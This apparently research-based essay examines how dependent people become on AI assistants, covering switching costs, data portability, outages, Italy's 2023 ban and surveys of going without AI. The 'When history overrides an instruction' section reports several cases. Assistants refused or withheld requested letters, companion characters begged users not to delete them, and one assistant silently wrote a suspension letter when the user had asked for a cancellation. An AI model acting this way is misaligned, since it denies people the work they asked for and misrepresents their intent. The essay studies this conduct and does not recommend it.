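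Taylor replies that regulators and other officials need discretion to do their work and can abuse it for private ends, so relying on them to protect people from companies may expose those people to abuse by the state. This is a fair warning, but it supports preferring exit where practicable, not requiring it everywhere. The republican argument therefore establishes that a user should be able either to leave or to hold the provider to account. Leaving is the more important of the two at present, because an ordinary subscriber has little say in how a provider runs its assistant. Switching providers is normally enough, since it ends the old provider's power over the user.

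### Consent that the user can take back

When the bookkeeper signed up, she allowed the provider to store her conversations and the assistant to read her email and draft letters that went out under her name. Without her agreement, this would be snooping and impersonation. According to the consent argument, an agreement she made two years ago can justify what happens today only if she could have withdrawn it in the meantime. Once she can no longer withdraw it, the fact that she goes along with the arrangement is not evidence that she still agrees.

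David Hume used similar reasoning against the theory that people consent to their government by staying in the country. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he doubted that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day can freely choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left. Hume thought that staying aboard did not show that the man consented to the captain's rule.

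In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should generally let adults make their own mistakes, but he made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery and so deliberately gives up the power to withdraw. "It is not freedom," he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, which this choice ends.

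Later philosophers disagreed about how far the exception reaches. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), took Mill's reasoning to support a narrow principle, that society may restrict a person's choice to preserve a wider range of freedom for that person. Robert Nozick rejected even the original exception, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery.

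Reliance on an assistant differs from Mill's case because nobody signs away their future in a single act. The bookkeeper agreed to one letter, then another, and could have refused each time. If she can no longer stop, she never agreed to that. Her situation is much milder than slavery, but she never made a deliberate decision to be bound, which is the one thing the voluntary slave has in his favor.

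The obvious objection is that people validly make commitments that are hard to undo. They take out mortgages, join the army and have children, and most of us would think it disrespectful to treat these decisions as void for that reason. Mill accepted much of this. He doubted that any agreement should be wholly irrevocable except those concerning "money or money's worth", an exception that would cover a year's subscription paid in advance. He also insisted that someone who has encouraged others to build their plans around him owes them something, even if he is free to leave.

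People may even want exit to be difficult. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In an example from Pettit that Taylor discusses, a man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If the man begs for it that evening, the friend can refuse without dominating him, because the refusal serves an interest he has declared. Similarly, a user trying to save money might ask an assistant to block changes to a budget for a day after each request.

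But the cupboard owner can still get his key back tomorrow. He accepted the delay for his own purposes and on terms he set. A user who can't leave because the provider keeps her records in a form no one else can read has not agreed to anything similar, and the difficulty serves the provider. Taylor adds that if many people offered to look after keys, the owner could choose among them and replace a bad one. The objection therefore shows that consent can survive when leaving is very difficult, especially if the person knew about the difficulty and had reasons to accept it, but not that consent survives when leaving is impossible.

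The consent argument supports a *power to withdraw*. The bookkeeper must be able to end the arrangement by saying so, and the provider must then stop using her data and reading her email. European data protection law already gives people part of this power. Where a company relies on consent to process personal data, people may withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

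A user can be free to stop using an assistant and still fail the exit test. The bookkeeper might be free to cancel everything today and still miss the 80% floor for months. As Hume's drowning man shows, a right to leave means little when leaving is ruinous. But there is a wide range between ruin and 80% in which she would manage badly and her continued use would still count as consent. On this argument alone, the floor for healthy reliance should be fairly low.

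### Insurance against losing the assistant

The insurance argument starts from the fact that even a fair provider with willing users can go out of business, suffer an outage, drop a feature or change its model so that familiar requests give worse results. A person without a fallback bears the risk of losing the service, and the better it works, the less often they are reminded of that risk. On this view, healthy reliance requires that they could get by if the service failed. European law requires banks to have tested exit plans for the same reason.

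In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways to deal with a possible loss. Market insurance pays money after the loss. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as a sprinkler does in a fire. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. A fallback is a form of self-insurance because it limits the damage when the assistant stops working but doesn't make that less likely to happen.

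Fallbacks cost something to maintain, so they are not always worth having. Let *p* be the chance of losing the assistant in a given year, *L* the loss without a fallback, *l* the smaller loss with one, and *k* the yearly cost of keeping it. On average, the fallback pays for itself if

*p* × (*L* − *l*) > *k*.

Suppose the bookkeeper has let her skills lapse entirely and would earn nothing for eight weeks if the assistant disappeared, a loss of $8,000. If she wrote letters unaided for an hour a week, she would lose only $1,000. At $40 an hour over 50 working weeks, this practice costs her $2,000 a year. Since it would save her $7,000 if she lost the assistant, it pays for itself only if the yearly chance of that loss is above about 29%. A second subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year. If it also limited the loss to $1,000, it would pay for itself at any yearly chance above about 3.4%.

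These invented figures leave out the usual reason for buying insurance, which is that a large loss can do more damage than its average cost reflects. If losing $8,000 would close her practice, she has good reason to pay more than the amount the formula gives. She might also know the odds and take the risk knowingly. The insurance argument is weaker against people who have thought about the risk than against those who haven't thought about it.

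A more serious objection is that a guaranteed supply may protect people better than a personal fallback. Hardly anyone in a modern city could manage for long without mains water or electricity. Societies deal with this by making the supply dependable, and few people think everyone needs their own well. When an energy company fails in Great Britain, the regulator appoints another to take over its customers, so their supply continues. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, this is protection against the loss itself, and it covers people who would never have organized a fallback. If a similar scheme moved the bookkeeper to a new assistant with her records intact, her weekly hour of practice would seem a waste of time.

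The comparison has limits, because one company's electricity is the same as another's. Two assistants can answer the same tax question differently, and one assistant can answer it differently after an update. A guarantee that *some* assistant will be available does not ensure that it will write acceptable letters, let alone replace one that the user treats as a friend. A guarantee also helps only users whose provider gave it before the failure.

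A replacement assistant also doesn't help if the same problem affects it. A second subscription is useless during a local internet failure, or when two apparently separate products run on the same underlying model and that model fails. It would also be useless if a professional body barred bookkeepers from entering client records into any assistant. A model running on a bookkeeper's own computer would still work in the first two cases, but the ban would cover it too.

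How strict the fallback should be therefore depends on what it is meant to cover. If a single company fails, being able to change provider is enough, as long as she has copies of her records and can switch before the next deadline. As insurance, being able to work without any assistant matters only if she loses access to all of them at once. Even then, a retired colleague who would take on the work at short notice would do just as well, provided the colleague didn't also depend on an assistant.

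## Changing provider: switching costs and personal context

How easily the bookkeeper can switch to a competitor depends largely on what she would have to rebuild. Over two years, mostly without meaning to, she has adapted her current assistant to her practice, and a competitor's assistant would start without those adaptations.

### When a move is worth its cost

A switching cost is what a customer loses by moving from one supplier to another that does the same job. In *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995), the economist Paul Klemperer listed several sources of these costs. Customers may own equipment that works only with the old product, or have to learn how the new one works. They may also face paperwork, lose a loyalty discount, doubt the new product's quality, or be attached to the old brand. AI assistants add a source that grows with use. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice,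 Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, notes that people build up conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files with one provider, which makes it harder to leave.

In the simplest version of the theory, a customer moves only if the competitor's advantage exceeds the switching cost. Let *a* be the competitor's monthly advantage, whether in better results or a lower price. Let *n* be the number of months the customer expects to stay with the competitor, and *S* the one-off switching cost. Moving pays if

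*a* × *n* > *S*.

One of the bookkeeper's clients is a translator who values his time at $30 an hour. He estimates he would need ten hours to re-teach a new assistant his glossaries, his customers' preferences and the layout of his invoices, so *S* is $300. If he expects to stay for two years, the competitor must be worth at least $12.50 a month more to him than his present assistant. Suppose the two are equally good and he now pays $20 a month. The competitor would have to charge less than $7.50 a month for him to switch. If the competitor also charges $20, his present provider could raise its price to almost $32.50 before he had a reason to switch.

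An import tool that cut the ten hours to two would lower *S* to $60, or $2.50 a month. His provider could then charge no more than about $22.50.

How long he stays matters as much as the hours. If he expects to switch again after six months to a still better assistant, this move has to be worth $50 a month to him to recover the $300. Rapid progress gives users more reasons to switch but less time to recover the cost of each switch. Import tools are especially valuable to people who switch often, because the tools save eight hours each time.

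Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), describe a pattern they call "bargains-then-ripoffs", in which sellers compete hard for uncommitted customers, then charge them more once leaving would be costly. The early bargain can make up for some or all of the later overcharge, so switching costs don't always leave customers worse off. A seller that can't charge old and new customers different prices has to choose between exploiting the old ones and attracting new ones. The need to attract new customers gives the bookkeeper some protection while many people are still choosing their first assistant, but that protection will weaken as the supply of new customers runs out.

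### Which parts of the context can move

The translator's ten hours are a guess. A better estimate would start from what his assistant has stored about him, because some of it takes seconds to copy and some can't be copied at all. The same is true for the bookkeeper.

| Layer of personal context | What the bookkeeper has | What she can take with her |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and files | Two years of chats about letters, deductions and her sister | A downloaded archive, useful if the new assistant can read it |
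| Saved memories | Short notes, such as which clients pay late | Nearly all of it, as plain text |
| Inferred profile | Conclusions the system has drawn from her chats, such as how blunt she likes to be with builders | Only what the old assistant writes out when she asks |
| Tuned workflows | Standing instructions, templates and requests she has refined by trial and error | The wording, but not the results it produced |
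| Connected accounts | Access to her email, calendar and documents | Nothing; she grants access again and cancels the old permission |

Workflows are easy to overlook. The bookkeeper may have learned that her assistant writes a good reminder if she asks for three short paragraphs and no apology. She can paste the same request into any other assistant, but it may write something curt, and she will have to experiment again. Someone who uses an assistant as a companion may mainly want to keep the way it replies, and people can grieve when they lose that.

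Connected accounts can also favor one company over others. Lisa (2026) reports in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that Google began linking its assistant, Gemini, to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search at the start of 2026. Someone who already keeps their email and photos with Google has little to set up in Gemini, whereas a competitor's assistant would depend on whatever access Google allows.

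Most of the context that moves easily between providers is a summary of something longer, and an experiment with contracts suggests how much a summary can lose. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 legal contracts and asked questions whose answers each lay in one passage. Replacing that passage with a summary lowered answer quality by 0.211 points, almost as much as the 0.222 lost by replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length. Both losses were large, since answers based on uncompressed documents scored about 0.5 in a related test.

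However, compressing the other passages made almost no difference. A short record can be as good as a long one if it keeps the right details, but nobody knows in advance which details those are. In another test, on 100 artificial records of an AI agent at work, deleting any single early observation cut the success rate from 100% to 1% or less.

A bookkeeper who switches AI assistants can fill a gap in the new one's context by typing the missing fact, but only if she notices the gap. If she gives the new assistant only a note that a client "sometimes pays late", it will write a plausible reminder even if the old transcript records that he had agreed with her to pay in March.

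### Import tools and a common format

In March 2026, Anthropic and Google each launched a tool for bringing context over from a competitor. Both rely on the fact that an assistant can describe in words what it has stored. To move saved memories to Claude, a user goes through four steps:

1. The user copies a ready-made request that Anthropic supplies.
2. They paste it into their old assistant, which responds with a list of what it has stored, such as personal details, projects and standing instructions.
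3. They paste the list into Claude's memory settings.
4. Claude adds the information to its own memory, where the user can check and correct it.

Google's tool for Gemini handles memories in much the same way. It also accepts past conversations, which the user downloads from the old provider as an archive and uploads to Google.

The copy-and-paste method works with any assistant that answers the request. It needs no agreement between the companies, and the old provider doesn't have to build anything. But the old assistant can leave things out of the list or get them wrong, and the user has no complete record to check it against, since even the summary that ChatGPT shows its own users is incomplete. The translator would spend much of the remaining two hours reading and correcting the list.

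An archive of conversations avoids this problem because it contains the original words, but each company arranges its export files differently. If five companies each wanted to accept files from the other four, they would need 20 converters in total, and would have to rewrite some whenever a company changed its files. With a common format, each company would need only one converter for sending and one for receiving, or 10 in total. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works on moving personal data between online services, has developed such a format for conversations.

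A format of this kind specifies how to record who wrote each message and when, but it doesn't require the new assistant to use the messages well. The bookkeeper could bring a perfect copy of two years of chats and find that the new assistant looks at them only when she asks about a particular one. For context to be fully portable, the new assistant must be able to use it, and that depends on the receiving company's memory system as much as on the file.

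### What European law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to data portability. If a company processes their personal data by automated means, based on their consent or a contract with them, they can obtain the data they have provided in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. They can also have the company send it directly to another company where technically feasible.

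In guidance from 2017, European data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include what people type in and what a service records as they use it, but not what the company infers from those records. On this reading, the bookkeeper has a right to a reusable copy of her own messages, but not to a conclusion the system has drawn about her temper. The assistant's replies are harder to classify, since she prompted them but did not write them.

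She can still ask to see the inferences under the separate right of access, but that right doesn't guarantee a format another assistant can use. The portability right also doesn't oblige a new provider to accept her data. So the law helps her most with transcripts, which companies already let people download, and least with the inferred profile, which she would find hardest to rebuild from memory.

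Two other European laws go further for some services. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time portability, but only for services the European Commission has designated. The Data Act's switching rules cover data that customers generate by using a cloud service, but not the provider's trade secrets. It is uncertain how far those rules apply to a consumer's chat assistant.

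### The price of reading a long history again

Moving a conversation to a new provider costs money even if the export is perfect, because the new model has to process the text. Providers charge software developers by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Each time someone adds a message, the model has to process everything that came before. To avoid repeating that work, a provider can store the results temporarily in a cache and charge much less for the unchanged text. A new provider has no cache of the conversation, so it charges full price to process it the first time.

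Lu and colleagues measured the difference by sending identical histories to two Chinese services, with DeepSeek as the old provider and Alibaba's Qwen as the new one.

| Length of history | Qwen's first charge compared with DeepSeek's cached charge | Qwen's first charge compared with DeepSeek's uncached charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% higher | 46.8% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% higher | 44.3% lower |
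| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% higher | 44.2% lower |

Qwen charges new customers nothing extra. The switching premium in the middle column looks large because DeepSeek has already processed the history and charges less to reuse the cached results. If the cache expired and DeepSeek had to process everything again, it would charge nearly twice as much as Qwen. Lu and colleagues therefore conclude that the apparent premium is the value of the old provider's cache. Part of the gap also arises because Qwen's system split the same text into more tokens, 1.38 times as many at 100,000 tokens.

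The sums are small in any case. At Qwen's listed price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, reading a 200,000-token history costs two or three US cents. At a hundred times that price, it would cost two or three dollars, and the new provider can build its own cache after the first reading. Someone with a flat monthly subscription would not see the charge. For the translator, even the higher amount is small compared with $300 worth of re-teaching.

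The charge for transferring conversation history to a new provider matters more to a business that runs thousands of long conversations through an API. Lu and colleagues suggest that the new provider could charge these customers less for the older parts of a transferred history. They calculate that this would cut the first charge by 4% to 68%, depending on how steep the discount was. No provider offers such a discount, and it would require a reliable way to check how old each part of the history was.

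### More copies and new owners

When the bookkeeper moves her context to a new provider, she creates another copy of it. The old provider keeps its version until she deletes it, and the exported archive may sit in her downloads folder for years. A jealous partner with two minutes at her unlocked laptop could also ask the assistant to list everything it has stored about her. The move affects her clients too, because their debts and tax affairs are in those chats and none of them chose the new provider.

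Zou asked AI users to choose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and in how the provider handled data. On average, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, and more when the task was sensitive. That is almost as much as the $12.50 a month that stood in the way of the translator switching to a competitor, so a difference in privacy could nearly decide on its own whether someone switches or stays.

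A user's context can also be transferred to another company without the user changing provider. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI companions, announced bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the service would keep running and user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

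For someone who relies on the service, this sale resembles the arrangement that moves customers of a failed British energy company to another supplier. Users don't lose the service overnight, and their companion keeps its memory of them. But the sale also gives their most private conversations to a company they have never dealt with. To prevent that, a user would have to delete their data as well as stop using the service, and download any conversations they wanted to keep first.

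### When history overrides an instruction

Stored history that a user would be sorry to lose can also get in the user's way. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls it "relational schema lock-in" when an assistant, without the user's permission, prioritizes its accumulated picture of the user over the user's current request.

Yang began by choosing 118 reports from thousands of search results for public posts in English and Chinese. One user asked for an image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and declined to help. Another user mentioned poor sleep, and the assistant later cited this when it refused an unrelated technical task. Users of companion or role-playing services described characters that begged them not to delete the app. Reports selected this way can't show how common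 such behavior is.

Yang tested this under controlled conditions by having six models talk with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee named Alex. Over ten rounds, the executive and the model settled on a view of that decision. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter, such as one offering Alex the job back. Each model went through this 45 times.

| Model | Letters delivered, out of 45 |
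|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 |
| GLM-5 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 |

Claude rarely refused outright. It usually withheld the letter and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Of the 197 letters the models delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, often an added apology. But when Yang sent the same requests in new conversations, with no history, the five models tested wrote the letter every time.

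That last result is good news for someone thinking of leaving, because a fresh start removed the problem entirely. It also complicates the case for import tools. If the bookkeeper has decided to be gentler with late payers, two years of imported notes about her firmness may make it harder for a new assistant to adjust. We don't know whether they would, because the history in Yang's experiment came from a single conversation, not stored memory, and newer models may behave differently.

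The consequences are more serious when the assistant alters the work without objecting. In an experiment, 360 people backed a startup in a scripted exercise, then decided to withdraw their funding and told an assistant to write a cancellation letter. For one group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the funding. Three-quarters of that group sent it, including 11 people who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. People whose assistant openly objected were less likely to send anything, but the letters they did send matched their request.

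A friend who remembers what you said last month can be right to question a sudden change of mind, and users sometimes want this from an assistant. One programmer in Yang's collection had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant followed his earlier rule and declined, and he was delighted. The models in the Alex experiment could also have waited to be asked for their opinion. When the executive asked for it after making the request, the models drew on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases.

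The exit test should therefore not count all personal context as a switching cost. Some of the context the bookkeeper would leave behind is useful, but some is out of date, and some may be making it harder for her to change her mind. An import tool serves her best if it lets her read the saved context and delete items before transferring it.

### How readily people move

The best evidence on actual behavior comes from bank card data. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) analyzed 114 billion transactions by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026 to find payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their main analysis included only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, when the card was probably the person's main one. This left 82 million consumers, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Paid AI customers switch providers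 as new models appear*.

*Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) reports that roughly 20% to 45% of new customers were still paying after a year, depending on the provider. The figures cover the two companies with the fullest record.

| Time since first payment | Still paying OpenAI | Still paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 77% | 65% |
| Three months | 65% | 50% |
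| Six months | 55% | 40% |
| One year | 45% | 30% |

Google kept just over 20% of its new customers for a year. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the share of its rival's customers who began paying it each month rose by about 25% in relative terms. A 10% price increase reduced demand by 46%.

Egan and colleagues infer from the low retention and the jumps around new releases that switching costs are low and that customers see little difference between the products. They expect this to limit what providers can charge. If they are right, the threat of customers leaving is holding prices down, at least for now, much as Hirschman's argument predicts.

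Averages like these may still hide people who are stuck. Of new OpenAI customers, 55% were still paying after six months, and about 82% of those were still paying six months later. For Anthropic, the figures are 40% and 75%. Longer-standing customers could be leaving less often because their assistant has built up more personal context, or simply because people who dislike a product tend to leave early. Card records can't distinguish between these explanations because they show payments, not what an assistant has stored.

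Many people already have a second assistant. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI and weighted the answers to match the population of AI users. Four in five had tried more than one assistant, but only about 43% used different ones as their main assistant for different kinds of task. Someone who writes letters with ChatGPT and code with Claude knows how both work and has an account with each, which makes moving easier, though they may also depend on both. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services was common but had become less so as each service could do more of what the others did.

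These numbers are weaker evidence of switching than they appear, because a canceled subscription can mean several things. The customer may have moved to a competitor, stopped using assistants, started using an employer's account, or dropped to the free version of the same assistant and kept all their saved memories. Only the first two are exits. A customer who starts paying in a way the card data don't capture would also appear to have left, even though they still subscribe.

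Paying customers are also a small minority. Egan and colleagues found that 2.9% of US consumers paid at least one of the four companies in April 2026. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reported a similar figure, 3% of households. The share is higher among people who use assistants, but even in Zou's survey only a quarter of ChatGPT's users paid for it themselves. People on free plans have no monthly bill to prompt them to decide whether to stay, so they might drift away without noticing or accumulate years of context with one provider.

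Both studies also leave open whether people who switch providers easily could manage without any assistant. Someone who paid OpenAI in the spring, Anthropic in the summer and Google in the autumn would pass the broad version of the exit test. But she might not have written a letter unaided all year, and her card statements would not show whether she still could.

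## Going without: what happens when people lose or give up an assistant

The most direct evidence on whether people could manage without an assistant comes from people who have had to. Some lost access when a service broke down, a company retired a model or a government banned a product, and researchers have asked a few heavy users to abstain. Most of these people went without their assistant only briefly or still had other AI tools, and many expected to get it back.

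### Four working days without a chatbot

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked eleven heavy users in South Korea to stop using AI assistants for four working days in a row. The team, based at the research university KAIST, recruited students and workers, including a DJ, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Whenever participants felt the urge to use an assistant, they noted in an online diary what they had wanted to ask, how stressful it was to do without, and how they would solve the problem instead. An interview of about an hour followed. One person broke the rules, so the results cover the other ten, aged 22 to 36.

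The ten participants wrote 200 diary entries over four days. The instructions asked each person for at least five a day, or 200 in total, so participants seem to have written the minimum. The count therefore doesn't measure how often they missed the assistant, and most of the findings come from the interviews.

Participants were uncomfortable and often slow. They compared the experience to living without a car, a dishwasher or a nearby convenience store. Several had forgotten how long their work used to take. The English teacher grew nervous when she saw how long it took to find materials, and she rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. One student avoided asking people for help because he didn't want to be a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could have looked up. He was still one of two participants who did ask people and found some of them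 more helpful than the assistant.

Some participants lowered their standards. A graduate student who always had ChatGPT revise her English emails to professors decided that her English didn't have to be perfect. That may be a good way to manage by the exit test, since an email only has to be clear enough for the professor to understand. Other participants put tasks off until the study was over. Postponement is harder to judge because the work still has to be done, and participants can use the assistant for it once the study ends.

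The four days also brought gains. Participants understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves, and they felt that the results were theirs. Because they could get less done, they had to decide what mattered most. Four of them became clearer about which skills were central to their profession, and some had been handing those tasks to the assistant. The graduate student saw this as a reason to keep relying on AI for coding, since she was a researcher, not a developer, and saw no need to learn to write code unaided. The exit test's formula leaves out these gains because *c(t)* only adds up losses.

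In the same interviews, some participants spoke bleakly about their own abilities. The junior developer called himself a developer who "can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said that she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, didn't think she could, and would have stayed out of the study if one had been due that week. A short break that people agree to in advance can easily leave out the tasks they would find hardest without the assistant.

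Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganized their work around instant help, not that they had lost skills. This seems right for someone who has become impatient with search engines, but less so for someone who never learned to do the job. The team chose participants partly for their scores on a dependency questionnaire, so the findings don't describe ordinary users. They also note that a month-long study might have had different results.

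### When help fails to arrive

The Korean participants knew when their time without an assistant would begin and end, but an outage comes without warning. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a working paper, examined Reddit discussions of the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 and found frustration, anxiety, jokes and attempts to cope. These discussions can't show how common such reactions were or how much people's work suffered.

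In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly divided 71 undergraduates in the American Midwest into three groups and measured their work on timed verbal, mathematical and writing tasks based on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. One group had no AI, one had ChatGPT throughout, and one expected to have ChatGPT but lost it to a staged technical fault.

Students who had ChatGPT throughout did better on the mathematical tasks, while verbal scores did not differ between the groups. The students who lost ChatGPT wrote significantly less and took longer than those who had never expected it. Because students were assigned to groups at random, long-term loss of skill can't explain the difference. Those who lost ChatGPT may have planned their work around help they expected but didn't get.

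Afterwards, the researchers offered the students a chance to improve their answers with an "advanced AI model" that gave wrong answers. Students who had gone through the disruption were more likely to accept them, although the failure might have been expected to make them more wary of AI. The results are preliminary, and with about 24 students in each group, the study needs repeating on a larger scale.

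If the pattern holds, a bookkeeper whose assistant fails on the morning of a filing deadline may work worse that day than she normally would without help. She may also be less careful when the assistant comes back and tells her that a deduction is legal. Neither problem shows that she couldn't give up the assistant, because someone who decides in May to stop using one in June is more like the students who never expected help. An unannounced interruption is a good way to test whether she is prepared for an outage, but a poor way to test whether she could stop using the assistant.

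### Italy's ban in 2023

The largest natural experiment, now mainly of historical interest, began on April 1, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to these concerns. Two research teams used GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare developers in Italy with those in nearby countries, and they reached different conclusions.

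*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers the first few days of the ban, while *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole ban and the weeks before and after it.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
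| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after |
| Effect on output overall | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced developers | Output rose briefly | Output suffered most |

Kreitmeir and Raschky found one overall loss. The chance that an Italian developer closed an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%. But less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing these developers down with faulty code or distracting them. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly.

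Bonabi and colleagues found that the losses during the ban went beyond output. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, knowledge sharing among developers, such as code review, increased by 9.6%.

The difference in length between the two studies probably explains most of the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software is written in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, which four days can't capture. Kreitmeir and Raschky's data also support this explanation, since the boost for less experienced developers peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. Other explanations look weaker. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, which could hide a fall in the amount of work, but they got similar results when they counted actions. Their results also changed little when they dropped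 each comparison country in turn.

Both results could therefore be correct. In the invented figures for the bookkeeper, her first week without the assistant is the worst. Italy's developers seem to have managed fairly well in the first days and done worse later. Perhaps they began with work they already understood and needed help only when they reached something unfamiliar. Neither team tested that explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that a good first week means a good month.

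The ban was also an imperfect test of going without an assistant, because GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, and rival chatbots still worked. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped after the announcement. Bonabi and colleagues checked for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference to the results. More important, the figures are averages across all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If only half of the developers had used it, a 6.4% average loss overall would mean an average loss of nearly 13% among users.

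ChatGPT was then four months old and mostly answered questions. Many developers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a ban today would presumably disrupt their work much more, though we can't tell how much more from estimates made in 2023.

### Unwilling or unable

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that in early 2025 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a new study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers did not want to work without AI.

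Some developers declined to take part in METR's study. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they were holding back certain tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of those. The remaining data suggest that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new ones 4%, but both estimates are compatible with no saving. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing.

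METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed, but METR believes developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

These developers had a median of ten years' experience, and their own explanations suggest that they could still program without AI but preferred not to. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours "but I have to spend 20 hours", even though METR paid by the hour and the slower way would have earned this developer $1,000 instead of $100. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

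A developer who would return for $300 an hour is only unwilling, whereas the Korean undergraduate who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT may be both unable and unwilling. If her account of herself is right, no hourly rate would have got the assignment done that week, and she added that she didn't really have the will to learn.

People can also struggle without an assistant after using one only briefly. In trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who lost AI help after about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who never had it.

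Someone who is able but unwilling to give up an assistant may still fail the exit test, because the reason they are unwilling may itself be a barrier to exit. The developer who needs 20 hours instead of two can do any one of these tasks unaided. But ten of them due in two weeks would take 200 hours, and two ordinary working weeks contain 80, so the developer has the skills for the job but can't keep up its present pace.

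Anyone studying how people manage without AI faces the same difficulty as METR. People who volunteer to stop using it are probably the ones who expect to cope, so their results will make stopping look easier than it is for everyone else.

### The price of a month without AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a broader group by asking US users whether they would give up all AI tools "for one month starting tomorrow morning" in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The team used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much users would need to be paid to go without the tools for a month.

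| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean payment needed | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed | $3.40 | $11.40 |

Half of users would therefore have given up AI for a month for $11.40 or less, which is less than the $20 the bookkeeper's translator client pays for his subscription. The mean is almost eleven times the median because some people want far more, and 12% refused even $500. The team capped valuations at $500, so this 12% contributes $60 to the mean, nearly half of it, and would contribute more without the cap. A month without AI would be a small nuisance for the typical user but a serious loss for a minority.

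Frequent use was the strongest sign of belonging to that minority. Regular users had a median valuation $36.90 higher than otherwise similar infrequent users. Using AI for work added about $9. A paid subscription added less than $3, so counting subscribers is a poor way to find the people who would struggle most. Valuations did not differ significantly by which assistant people used or whether they used several, which fits other evidence that many users regard the products as interchangeable.

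In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median valuation was only 52 cents. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the median more than tripled while the mean rose by 27%, which suggests that AI had become harder to give up for ordinary users as well as enthusiasts. The exact increase is uncertain because the paper gives a different 2025 median, $2.27, in some places.

The rise has not continued steadily. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, these tools were worth $183 billion a year to all US users in July 2026, up from about $172 billion in March. More people were using them, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

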